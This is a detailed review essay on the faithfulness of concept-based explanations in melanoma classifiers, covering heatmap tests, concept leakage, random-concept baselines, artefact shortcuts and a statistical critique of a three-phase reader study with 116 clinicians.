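This result applies to some heatmap methods and does not show that Grad-CAM is one of them. But passing the test is a minimum requirement, because it shows only that a method's maps depend on the network in some way.

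### Concepts predicted from the wrong place

A network can also identify a concept correctly without using the part of the image where it appears. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made heatmaps for individual concepts in bottleneck models that identify birds. With each of the several heatmap methods they used, the heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird and the one for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that a part of the bird did not need to be visible for models to make a prediction about it.

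The labels probably explain much of this. In the bird collection, every image of a species has the same concept labels, so a network that recognises the species from its head can predict the colour of its legs. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) found the same problem in chest X-rays. When the concept labels depended only on the class of the image, the heatmaps for all the concepts were very similar.

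*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), a study of the same bird collection, found that labels for individual images consistently brought the networks' responses closer to the right body part. Designing a network to draw on small patches of the image was not enough by itself. The 2024 melanoma system should do better than the bird models here, because dermatologists labelled each image and outlined the criteria on it. But if knowing the diagnosis influenced their choices, the labels still have some of the same weakness.

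Margeloiu and colleagues warn that existing heatmap methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models, so some of the errors may come from the maps rather than the networks. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoid this problem by testing the concept scores directly. In one test, they cover the region where a concept appears, separately cover the region of an unrelated concept, and compare how much the score changes.

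In an invented example, a mole has thick lines in the upper left and black dots in the lower right, and the network gives thick lines a score of 0.83. If covering the lines reduces the score to 0.30 and covering the dots leaves it at 0.81, the network is probably using the lines. If covering the lines leaves it at 0.80 and covering the dots reduces it to 0.45, the network is predicting lines from dots. Covered regions look unnatural, which could also change the score, but both images have one, so comparing them partly allows for this.

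Raman and colleagues also searched for the changes outside a concept's region that would most alter its score, and compared real images that shared a concept but differed in other ways. They found that many concept models in practical use respond to irrelevant regions, even when the training data contain no misleading correlations. They argue that this happens because the models can't always tell one concept from another.

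Dermoscopic criteria are harder to test by covering them than parts of a bird are. A pigment network may extend across most of a lesion, with dots and streaks lying on top of it, so covering one criterion often covers part of another. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) includes a deletion test on ordinary skin photographs, but its annotations for those photographs mark the location of the whole lesion. The test can therefore show whether a classifier uses the lesion, but not which structure within it.

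Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison for melanoma in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained several concept models, including a version of the 2024 system, on the 3,611 images that Chanda and colleagues had annotated. An ordinary bottleneck model produced broad, unspecific Grad-CAM maps. The 2024 system's maps fitted the lesions better, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its training on outlines.

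Fang and colleagues' own model bases its concepts on the internal code of an image generator. To locate a criterion, the software gradually strengthens or weakens it in the code, redraws the lesion each time, and marks the pixels that change early and keep changing. The researchers consider these maps the most precise, but their only evidence is example images. They could have used the collection's outlines to calculate an overlap score. Their model and the 2024 system named the criteria equally well, with an average F1 score of 63%.

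### Audits that start without a list of criteria

All these tests begin with a concept someone chose, so they can miss a cue that nobody thought of. To look for such cues, Yan and colleagues made Grad-CAM heatmaps for a sample of training images, combined each heatmap with its image, and used software to group the similar ones. A person then examined each group and named what its images had in common. In a ResNet50 trained on ISIC 2019 and 2020 images, the groups showed that the model often relied on dark corners, dark borders, hairs or air pockets when predicting melanoma, and on dark borders or rulers when predicting benign lesions.

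The researchers then tried to remove the network's dependence on these cues. They fitted a concept activation vector to each artefact and to each of 12 clinical concepts from Derm7pt, and rebuilt the network as a kind of post-hoc concept bottleneck. During training, they penalised the model whenever a forbidden concept affected its output.

To test the method, the researchers assembled five sets of images. In each set, all the training images with one diagnosis had the same artefact, but the test images did not follow this pattern. The table gives the percentage of test images that each version diagnosed correctly.

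| Artefact in the training images | Ordinary network | Rebuilt on concepts | Rebuilt, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners (melanomas) | 60.9 | 59.4 | 83.2 |
| Dark borders (benign lesions) | 72.1 | 73.4 | 75.9 |
| Rulers (benign lesions) | 77.9 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| Hairs (benign lesions) | 64.3 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Air pockets (melanomas) | 60.6 | 60.4 | 62.2 |

The penalty helped greatly with dark corners and hairs. For rulers, the gain of 2.5 points was smaller than the variation between training runs. The middle column is the most relevant to explanations by criteria, because rebuilding the network on named concepts barely changed its accuracy, and the rebuilt model was still misled by dark corners. A reader could have noticed the problem because "dark corners" was one of the concepts in this experiment, but a list restricted to dermoscopic criteria would have hidden it.

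Like the 2024 system's first check, Yan and colleagues' search is unlikely to find a cue that has no particular location, because it starts from Grad-CAM maps. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead used altered images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps. None of the five explains its diagnoses by criteria.

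For each classifier, they trained an image generator to change a lesion just enough to move the classifier's score to a chosen level. The altered image had to look realistic, produce the intended score, and stay close enough to the original for the generator to recover the original from it. The generator made two versions of each lesion, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Because the same generator made both, any quirk in how it rendered images would tend to appear in both.

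Two dermatologists then compared the versions without knowing which was which. They chose the one that looked more like melanoma, then described in their own words every difference they noticed. This produced thousands of responses.

Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. Darker lesions usually got higher melanoma scores, as a dermatologist would expect. For dermoscopic images, three of the classifiers also responded to an atypical pigment network, and some responded to a blue-whitish veil. But the classifiers also used the surrounding skin. Hair usually lowered the melanoma score of a dermoscopic image, while brown spots on the background skin lowered the score for some classifiers and raised it for others.

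The dermatologists also noticed that one version was often pinker than the other. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of colour by changing it directly in 20,260 dermoscopic images, without the generator. Pinker images got lower melanoma scores from the classifier DeepDerm and higher ones from the app Scanoma, consistent with the altered pairs. A tint like this covers both the lesion and the surrounding skin, so comparing heatmap values inside and outside the lesion would probably not reveal its effect.

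The audit is less informative about how much each feature affects a classifier. The two dermatologists could have noted a feature often because it had a strong effect, or because it was easy to see. The generator also didn't separate some possible causes, so when the background skin became darker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to lighting. If a classifier used a pattern that dermatologists have no word for, the two dermatologists might not have reported it.

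The same procedure could test a system that names criteria. A generator would alter an image of a lesion until the "thick lines" score rose or fell, and dermatologists who didn't know which score was targeted would describe what had changed. If they mostly wrote "darker", the score would be mislabeled.

### Testing the audits themselves

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a change in an altered image may reflect the generator's training or an artefact of the method rather than the classifier's decision boundary. DeGrave and colleagues could confirm the effect of colour because software can change colour alone, but they had no reliable way to add or remove an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

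Rahman and colleagues tried to test this with a generator that has a separate setting for each of the seven checklist criteria. They raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the other six fixed, and recorded how a classifier's score changed. To check the audit itself, they applied it to classifiers they had trained to detect a single criterion, so they knew what result to expect.

The first version failed because a classifier trained to detect a blue-whitish veil responded far more to the settings for vessels and pigmentation than to the one for the veil. The problem was its training images. Another model had scored 33,126 images for the veil, and only 41 of them reached 0.5, so the "high veil" and "low veil" groups hardly differed in the veil but differed considerably in their vessels and pigment network. The classifier had apparently learned to label these other differences as "veil", and a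 bottleneck model could easily do the same.

The researchers then paired images that differed in one criterion but were closely matched on the other six and on the diagnosis. The audit identified the right criterion for all 16 classifiers trained on such pairs, while concept activation vectors did so for only 11. The labels used to pair the images came from the same model that had supplied the generator's labels, so both sets could have contained the same mistakes. With labels from a separate model, the audit passed again for pigment network, vessels and pigmentation, but there were too few suitable pairs to test regression structures.

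Classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses also produced statistically significant effects, although they had nothing real to learn. Significance alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses a criterion, which is a concern for earlier skin studies that relied on it. The size of the effect was more useful. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma score in all 21 melanoma classifiers in this comparison, and the increase was about four times as large as in the classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses.

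Even this result isn't specific to pigmentation, because the pigmentation setting increased the veil more than it increased pigmentation, according to the separate model. The settings for streaks, for dots and globules, and for the veil did not control their criteria well enough to use. The separate model could barely distinguish atypical from typical networks in PH2, with an AUC of 0.58. A classifier that passed the audit for "pigment network" may therefore have detected only that a network was present, although it is an irregular network that is evidence for melanoma.

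## Whether the diagnosis depends on the criteria shown

Even if a classifier's score for thick lines really measures thick lines, its diagnosis may depend on something else. One test is to change a criterion's score by hand and see whether the diagnosis changes. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) calls performance under such corrections the only robust indicator that a concept bottleneck model is interpretable. That is a little strong, because a model could respond correctly whenever someone corrected its "streaks" score, even if the score it computes itself measures darkness. But if no correction ever changes the diagnosis, the diagnosis doesn't depend on the criteria.

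### Changing a criterion by hand

The table applies this test to five designs. The answers follow from the published methods, so they need no experiment.

| Design | What goes into the diagnosis | Effect of deleting a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| ExAID | The network's activations | None |
| Post-hoc bottleneck | The criteria scores | The melanoma score changes by an amount anyone can calculate |
| Bottleneck with raw activations added | The criteria scores and the activations | The melanoma score changes, perhaps very little |
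| 2024 system | The number of melanoma criteria detected | The count falls by one |
| 2025 system | The network's activations | None |

The 2024 system's diagnosis depends entirely on the criteria it detects. Deleting one of two detected melanoma criteria changes the diagnosis to nevus, but deleting one of four does not. Chanda and colleagues also mention an output layer with one neuron, which could not score each criterion separately. This probably refers to the plain ResNet50 they used for comparison, because they describe the diagnosis as following from the criteria in their overview of the system.

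The diagnosis depends on the criteria the system detected, but the screen may not have shown all of them. If the text left out criteria scoring below 0.7, as one of the paper's descriptions implies, a lesion with thick lines at 0.83 and black dots at 0.65 would appear as a melanoma explained by thick lines alone. A dermatologist who knew the rule would see only one criterion and think the system had made a mistake.

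In the 2025 system, the diagnosis and the criteria come from separate outputs of one network, each with its own final weights. A much smaller version could end in two activations, with a melanoma score equal to the first activation plus a tenth of the second, and a streaks score equal to the second alone. A lesion with activations (−2, 3) would then get a melanoma score of −1.7 and a streaks score of 3, so this smaller version would diagnose a nevus while reporting streaks with high confidence.

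Chanda and colleagues don't describe a step that reconciles the two outputs. The outputs probably agree on most lesions, because they share a network and the annotators chose the criteria to explain the diagnosis. But the diagnosis output was also trained on images without annotations, so it may use features only weakly related to any criterion. The researchers could check how often the outputs conflict by applying the old two-criteria rule to the new criteria scores and comparing the result with the new diagnosis. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the diagnosis depends on the criteria.

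A conflict could prompt a doctor to look again, as in the ExAID example, but the 2025 display would hide most of the conflict because it shows only the most confident explanation.

### How a score can carry the diagnosis

A model that responds to corrections can still mislead if its concept scores carry information about the diagnosis beyond what the named concepts mean, which is called leakage.

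In an invented example, 100 lesions all have streaks, and half of them are melanomas. Streaks can't separate the two groups. But a network trained on criteria and diagnoses together could learn to give streaks a score of 0.9 in the melanomas and 0.6 in the nevi. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as correct detections, and the doctor reads "streaks present" every time. The final step can use the difference:

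melanoma score = 10 × streaks score − 7.5

Every melanoma now scores 1.5 and every nevus −1.5. The model classifies all 100 lesions correctly, apparently by using a criterion that is useless for this group.

Joint training can favor leaky scores. In this example, lowering the score for the nevi from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the average criterion loss by 0.20, but it cuts the average diagnosis loss from 0.69, the lowest possible if every lesion had the same score, to 0.20. The leaky scores therefore give a lower total loss unless λ, the weight on the criterion loss, is above about 2.4.

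Suppose a dermatologist examines one of the nevi, agrees that it has streaks, and sets the streak score to 1. The melanoma score rises from −1.5 to 2.5, so confirming a correct finding has made a correct diagnosis wrong. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* that corrections can backfire when a model relies on leaked information.

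### Measuring leakage

Two papers from 2025 propose ways to measure leakage in bits. When half the lesions are melanomas, a doctor who knows nothing else about a lesion has one bit of uncertainty about its diagnosis. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, calculate how much the scores reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the true criteria:

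leakage = H(diagnosis | true criteria) − H(diagnosis | true criteria and scores)

H is the remaining uncertainty. In the streaks example, the true criterion leaves one bit of uncertainty and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit. With real data, researchers would estimate the two quantities by training one classifier on the true criteria and another on the true criteria plus the scores, then comparing their losses.

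Makonnen and colleagues tried this on artificial data in which they controlled the leakage. The estimates generally fell when the leakage did, most reliably when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. A few estimates in the smallest setting were negative, which is impossible for a true amount of information. Their medium-sized datasets had 2,000 cases, about as many as the 1,981 lesions annotated for the 2024 system, so the method might work for melanoma.

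Parisini and colleagues compare each score with its own criterion. Moreau and colleagues write the measure compactly:

leakage of a criterion = max(0, [I(score; diagnosis) − I(true criterion; diagnosis)] / H(diagnosis))

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The streaks score provides one bit about the diagnosis and real streaks provide none, so the result is 1. A companion measure makes the same comparison for pairs of criteria, and would detect a streaks score that predicted a blue-whitish veil better than real streaks do.

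In one of Parisini and colleagues' tests, the answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. With λ at 0.01, the score for the first concept tracked the answer more closely than it tracked the concept. Across models, the two measures strongly predicted how performance changed under corrections. Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four main causes: too few concepts, too little training on them, a final step that can't combine them properly, and concept representations with room for extra information.

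Moreau and colleagues used the first of these measures as a training penalty. They tested it on news articles with pictures, but not on skin images. The penalty greatly reduced leakage, and the model stayed about as accurate as one without a bottleneck.

### What a threshold removes, and what the labels put back

A threshold would remove all the leakage in the streaks example, because 0.6 and 0.9 would both become "present". The 2024 system effectively applies one, since its rule counts detected criteria and ignores how high their scores are. It also has no diagnosis loss, so training does not directly reward encoding the diagnosis in a score.

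Parisini and colleagues hold that, by definition, a model can't leak if it passes on only yes-or-no concepts and learns them separately from the diagnosis. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which yes-or-no concepts did leak, though less than graded scores. Mistakes are one possible cause. If a network misses streaks more often in nevi than in melanomas, a "yes" for streaks is stronger evidence of melanoma than the streaks themselves.

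The 2024 labels may contain lopsided mistakes of this kind before any training begins, because the annotators knew the diagnosis. Suppose that in the same 100 lesions they record streaks in 45 of the melanomas but in only 15 of the nevi, because streaks don't help explain a diagnosis of nevus. The streak label then carries about 0.3 bits of information about the diagnosis, although real streaks carry none. A threshold can't remove this information, because the label is already a yes or no. A network that reproduced the labels perfectly would also score zero on both leakage measures, since they treat the labels as the truth.

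"Melanoma simulator" is the extreme case, because the label means the lesion is benign. The 2024 counting rule does not use this label, but a trained final step could base the diagnosis on the label's score alone.

### Random concepts that predict almost as well as real ones

In June 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that high accuracy doesn't mean a post-hoc bottleneck's concepts are meaningful. They replaced the concept vectors with random directions, which stand for nothing, and trained only the final classifier. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, models with real concepts did only marginally better than models with the same number of random ones.

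*[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* confirmed most of the original paper's claims but could not fully reproduce its finding that post-hoc bottlenecks preserve the original network's performance.

Schmalwasser and colleagues explain the success of random concepts by reconstruction. A network's activations are numerous, but they vary together, so a much smaller set of underlying numbers may determine them all. Suppose a network has three activations that always take the form (s, t, s + t). Two random concept vectors, (1, −1, 2) and (0, 2, −1), give these scores:

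score 1 = s − t + 2(s + t) = 3s + t

score 2 = 2t − (s + t) = t − s

A lesion with scores of 5 and 1 must have s = 1 and t = 2, so its activations were (1, 2, 3). The final step can recover these activations and apply the original network's diagnostic weights. Naming the two scores "streaks" and "veil" would not change the model's accuracy.

The researchers prove that exact recovery is possible when the activations have this simple linear structure and there are at least as many random concepts as underlying numbers. For curved structures, they rely on a more general theorem, in which the number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to how many underlying numbers there are, but only slowly with the number of activations. The proof shows that a suitable final step exists, and the measured accuracies suggest that training finds something close to it.

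None of their experiments used skin images. Lists of dermoscopic criteria are short, which should make reconstruction harder. But telling melanoma from nevus takes much less information than sorting photographs into 100 categories. A network trained on only those two diagnoses probably separates them along one main direction, and a few random vectors might capture enough of that direction to tell them apart.

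To test the concepts themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images of shapes with known colours and textures. They replaced each model's trained final step with one that gives the right answer when it receives the true concepts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model learned its concepts | Concepts | Answers, trained final step | Answers, correct final step |
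|---|---|---|---|
| From images like those in the task | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| From labels with 25% random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| From images that looked different | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| From labels by CLIP, an image-text model | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| From labels by Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained final step hid every failure. The lower three rows show the effects of the researchers' two sources of unfaithfulness, mismatched image collections and consistent labelling errors. Random errors in a quarter of the labels did little harm because nothing in the images predicted them. Errors by annotators who know the diagnosis would be harmful, because many features of a lesion predict its diagnosis.

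These results favour the 2024 design. Its counting rule can't adjust for scores that don't measure the criteria they're named after, so its balanced accuracy of 81% is stronger evidence that the scores do measure those criteria than it would be with a trained final step. It isn't proof, because the count would still usually give the right diagnosis if all the melanoma scores rose together whenever a lesion looked suspicious.

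### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a useful model often has to leak, or use information from outside its list of concepts, because most such lists are incomplete. For instance, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if none of its concepts covers scales. Restricting a model to an incomplete list makes it less accurate, and only information from outside the list can restore that accuracy.

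On this account, leakage is benign when the extra information supplies what the concepts leave out and each concept's own information sits in a part of the model that a user can edit. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga penalises wrong answers that the model gives when all its concepts have the correct values.

The main experiment used 200 bird species and only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled units identified 73.3%, and it recognised the concepts about equally well. Correcting its concepts improved its answers further, whereas some other leaky designs barely responded to corrections. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, but only 2.0 when the leaky model lacked the penalty.

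The accuracy argument for leakage is hard to dismiss, because the model without leakage made about twice as many mistakes. But Espinosa Zarlenga created that gap by removing 90 concepts. The 2024 melanoma system did about as well as a plain network trained on the same images, so there is no sign yet of a comparable loss of accuracy that leakage could reduce.

Parisini and colleagues use a medical example to reach the opposite conclusion. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers, so the model learns to encode information about spread in the concept scores. A clinician can't check that information, and correcting the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

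Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more. This is fair when comparing models, but a doctor with one patient needs to know whether the named criteria or the hidden information determined this diagnosis. If the final step is a simple weighted sum, software could show how much each contributed, such as 0.4 points from the criteria and 2.1 from everything else. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that hidden information may include misleading cues, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general. It is a particular concern in dermoscopy because rulers and ink in the images could influence the diagnosis through the unlabelled units without appearing among the criteria.

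Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the intervention test and defends models that pass it. This defence doesn't extend to the 2025 melanoma system, which doesn't use its criteria scores to make the diagnosis.

### How much the criteria leave out

The less complete a skin classifier's concepts are, the more leakage it needs. Wermelinger and colleagues estimated how incomplete such concepts are using SkinLex, a dataset they assembled in 2026 from four public collections. Each of its 20,411 records marks 48 concepts, such as "plaque", "scale" and "brown", as present or absent. They trained one classifier to predict nine groups of skin disease from the concepts, and another from image features produced by DINOv3, a general vision model. The classifier using concepts reached an average AUC of 0.856, and the one using image features reached 0.891.

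The concepts therefore contained most but not all of the information that the second classifier could use. The researchers also fitted a model to the same records they scored it on, so that it could memorise the answers. It still reached only 0.940, because some records with different diagnoses had identical concepts, and no final step could separate them without extra information. The researchers could also drop up to 18 of the 48 concepts without a significant fall in AUC, so the list was partly redundant as well as incomplete.

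The gap of 0.035 is a rough guide. Clinicians labelled the concepts directly in two of the collections, which supply 44% of the records. The other records have labels extracted from experts' captions. If features were wrongly marked absent because a caption didn't mention them, the concepts would look less informative than they are. The experts may also have mentioned the features that supported their diagnosis, which would make the concepts look more informative.

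SkinLex provides even less evidence about melanoma in particular, because melanomas make up only 2.3% of the records, most of the images are ordinary photographs, and the concepts are general clinical terms instead of dermoscopic criteria. A direct test would give one classifier the dermatologists' criteria for a set of melanomas and nevi, give another the images, and compare their diagnoses. This test would not be conclusive with the 2024 annotations, because criteria chosen to fit a known diagnosis would make the list look more complete than it is.

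The best hint comes from dermatologists, who in Argenziano's 2011 study were slightly more accurate on both melanomas and monitored nevi with pattern analysis than with the seven-point checklist at its standard threshold. The checklist's seven criteria apparently leave out some of what an expert sees in the whole lesion.

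## The three-phase study of 116 clinicians

A doctor who reads "melanoma, strong evidence of thick lines" can't check whether the lines determined the diagnosis, but the explanation may still change her decision. Between July and December 2022, Chanda and colleagues tested how such explanations affected 116 clinicians. An effect was far from certain, because participants in the only earlier large reader study of explanations in dermoscopy had mostly ignored them.

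The researchers expected the explanations to increase accuracy, confidence and trust. Before collecting data, they registered their hypotheses and analysis plan on the Open Science Framework, a public website. Registration makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results.

### Who took part

The researchers emailed clinicians through their own network and used contact details from university clinics and an international dermoscopy society. They also approached private clinics. In return for taking part, clinicians could be listed as collaborators on the paper. Of the 116 who finished, 82 were board-certified dermatologists, 33 were dermatologists in training, and one was a nurse consultant specialising in skin cancer screening.

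The clinicians worked in at least 33 countries, according to Nature Portfolio's *Reporting summary*, a form that the researchers completed for the journal. Forty-one had more than ten years' experience as dermatologists. The researchers acknowledge on the form that their recruitment favoured people at university clinics with an interest in research, and that doctors in public hospitals and private practices were under-represented. Only seven participants said they rarely used dermoscopy. The results therefore mostly describe people who already knew the criteria well.

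### Three rounds with the same lesions

The researchers randomly divided the clinicians into 14 groups and gave each group its own set of 14 lesions, seven melanomas and seven nevi. All 196 lesions came from the classifier's test set. Each clinician made 15 diagnoses per phase, because the researchers repeated the third image without warning after the twelfth to measure how consistent the answers were. According to the paper, each group had four to six clinicians, but 116 clinicians in 14 groups averages about eight.

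| Phase | Months in 2022 | What the clinician saw | What the clinician recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No support | July to October | The image | Diagnosis, criteria with outlines, confidence |
| 2. Plain AI support | November | The image and the classifier's diagnosis | Diagnosis, confidence, trust |
| 3. Explained AI support | December | The image, the diagnosis, and the criteria in words and outlines | Diagnosis, confidence, trust |

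The same classifier supplied the diagnoses in phases 2 and 3, so the clinicians received identical advice in both, and phase 3 added only the explanation. In both phases, the researchers told the clinicians the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. They did not reveal that the lesions were the same in every phase, and they left at least two weeks between phases.

Clinicians chose "melanoma", "nevus (excise)" or "nevus (leave in)" as their diagnosis. The second option reflects doctors' common practice of removing moles they think are probably harmless. In the main analysis, both nevus options counted as a diagnosis of nevus. Clinicians also rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the classifier's diagnosis, each from 1 to 10.

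Seven of the 116 clinicians came from a pilot study and joined in phase 2, having never seen these lesions before. The comparison of phases 1 and 2 therefore covers the other 109, and the comparison of phases 2 and 3 covers all 116.

### Accuracy rose with the AI's diagnosis but barely with its reasons

The table gives the clinicians' average results. The balanced accuracies come from the published paper, and the sensitivities and specificities from a table in the preprint by Chanda and colleagues.

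| Phase | Balanced accuracy (95% confidence interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 66.2% (63.8% to 68.7%) | 59.6% | 72.8% |
| Plain AI support | 72.3% (70.2% to 74.3%) | 63.9% | 80.8% |
| Explained AI support | 73.2% (71.0% to 75.3%) | 67.9% | 78.6% |

Seeing the classifier's diagnosis raised the clinicians' average balanced accuracy by 6.1 percentage points (P < 0.0001). Seventy-seven clinicians improved, 31 got worse and one stayed the same. Adding the explanation raised the average by another 0.9 points, which was not significant (P = 0.34). This time 52 improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same.

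With 14 different lesions, one more correct diagnosis raises a clinician's balanced accuracy by about seven points. The 0.9-point gain therefore equals one extra correct diagnosis for every eight clinicians. Chanda and colleagues wrote in a post about the study on a Springer Nature website that the lack of a significant improvement came "much to our surprise".

The classifier's balanced accuracy was 81%, so a clinician who copied its diagnoses would have scored about that on average. Even with explanations, the clinicians in the study scored roughly eight points lower.

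The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but the explanations may still have had a small effect. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the P value, runs from about one percentage point worse to nearly three points better. It would be somewhat narrower if the published P value already includes the researchers' correction for multiple comparisons. In 2025, the same group reported a gain of 2.8 points with a redesigned system.

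The researchers did not choose the sample size with such an effect in mind. They justified it on Nature Portfolio's form by the central limit theorem, which they took to require at least 30 participants. The theorem helps justify using a t-test, but it doesn't determine how small a difference the test can detect. Judging again from the P value, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about two to three points with 116 clinicians.

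### More melanomas named, but hardly any more removed

With explanations, clinicians were slightly more likely to diagnose melanoma. They correctly identified four more of every hundred melanomas, but also mistook about two more of every hundred nevi for melanomas. These changes partly offset each other, so the overall change was small.

The decision to remove a lesion matters more to the patient than the doctor's diagnosis, because a pathologist will examine whatever the doctor removes. The preprint also reports results based on this decision, counting a melanoma as correctly handled if the clinician chose either "melanoma" or "nevus (excise)".

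| Phase | Melanomas excised | Nevi left in place |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 74.5% | 57.6% |
| Plain AI support | 90.3% | 48.8% |
| Explained AI support | 90.5% | 46.0% |

The classifier's diagnosis led clinicians to remove about 16 more melanomas in every hundred, but also about nine more nevi. Adding the explanations led them to remove almost no more melanomas and about three more nevi. Evidently, clinicians had already marked most of the melanomas they newly recognized in phase 3 for removal in phase 2, as suspicious nevi, and the explanations mainly changed the diagnosis.

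These differences are small, and the tables give no significance tests for them, so they are weak evidence that explanations lead to unnecessary surgery. The removals are also hard to call mistakes, since a doctor had biopsied every one of these nevi in real life. But the excision figures support a benefit even less than the main result does. The average of the two columns, calculated as for balanced accuracy, fell from 69.6% to 68.2% with explanations.

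### Experience with dermoscopy

Clinicians who reported more experience with dermoscopy gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations. The rank correlation was 0.2 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.37, P = 0.03), so experience accounted for about 4% of the variation in the clinicians' gain rankings.

The pattern was clearest at the two ends of the scale. The 15 clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained the most. The seven who rarely used dermoscopy were the most accurate group with plain AI support, and their accuracy fell the most when they saw explanations. This is plausibly because an expert can check whether the finger-like projections that the classifier names are really there, while a beginner may only find the terms confusing. But with only seven clinicians, the group's high accuracy with plain AI support could have been luck, in which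 case it would probably have fallen in the next phase even without explanations.

The researchers have described this result with varying confidence. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, they told a reviewer that dermatologists who knew the descriptive terms of Harald Kittler, one of their co-authors, benefited more than those who didn't. But the study measured experience by how much dermoscopy the clinicians did and how long they had worked as dermatologists, neither of which shows whether they knew those terms. In the Springer Nature post, Chanda and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the most experienced group was too small for statistically sound claims, which seems the better reading.

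### How large were the rises in confidence and trust?

Chanda and colleagues reported that, compared with plain AI support, explanations significantly increased clinicians' confidence by 12.25% (95% confidence interval 9.06% to 15.74%) and their trust by 17.52% (13.74% to 21.6%), with P below 0.0001 for both.

Someone who read these percentages might assume that average trust rose from 6.7 to about 7.9 on the ten-point scale. The other figures in the paper imply a much smaller rise. They give average ratings separately for the 1,218 cases in which the classifier was certain and the 496 in which it was not. Weighting each average by its number of cases gives the overall average. For confidence with plain AI support, the calculation is:

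(1,218 × 7.54 + 496 × 7.47) / 1,714 = 7.52

The table shows the results of the same calculation for both ratings.

| Rating | Plain AI support | Explained AI support | Rise in points | Rise in the average | Rise the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 7.52 | 7.78 | 0.26 | 3.5% | 12.25% |
| Trust | 6.72 | 6.95 | 0.23 | 3.5% | 17.52% |

The pooled averages and the 3.5% figures are calculated from the published subgroup averages and do not appear in the main paper. The supplementary tables support them. In the preprint, Chanda and colleagues list average confidence of 7.52 and 7.78 in the two phases, and average trust of 6.72 and 6.96.

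The researchers compared ratings image by image, so the most likely explanation is that they calculated a percentage change for each image and then averaged the percentages. This gives a different result from averaging the ratings first.

In an invented example, a clinician rates her trust for three lesions as 2, 8 and 8 with plain AI support, and as 4, 7 and 7 with explanations. Her average rating is 6 both times. But the first rating rises by 100% and the other two each fall by 12.5%, so the average percentage change is a rise of 25%.

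The method inflates the result because the same change in points is a larger percentage of a low rating than of a high one, as *Analysis of data with dependent measures in clinical and experimental studies* also notes for medical outcomes. A change from 1 to 8 is a rise of 700%, while a change from 8 to 1 is a fall of only 87.5%. The average percentage change would therefore be positive even if clinicians' ratings fluctuated between phases with no overall trend.

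This may also be why the reported percentage increase was larger for trust than for confidence, although both averages rose by about the same amount. Clinicians' trust in the classifier averaged only 4.8 when they disagreed with its diagnosis, so low ratings, which can produce large percentage increases, were probably more common for trust.

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* reports a more extreme version of this problem in a trial of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The researchers planned to calculate, for each patient, how much of the symptom burden on statins also appeared on a placebo. Some patients had fewer symptoms on statins than on no tablets, which made their individual ratios meaningless. The average ratio was 2.2, with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7. On statistical advice, the researchers pooled the patients' scores before dividing, and the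 ratio became 0.90. Ratings from 1 to 10 can't produce results as extreme as the first one, but pooling first would have avoided the inflation in the melanoma study too.

The reader data are public, so anyone could settle the matter by repeating the calculation on the individual ratings. The reviewers' comments in the *Peer Review File* don't mention the percentages.

The quarter-point rise in average confidence that followed the explanations is equivalent to one rating in four going up by a single point while the rest stayed the same. The classifier's diagnosis had a larger effect. Average confidence was 6.66 without support and 7.52 with plain AI support, an increase more than three times as large.

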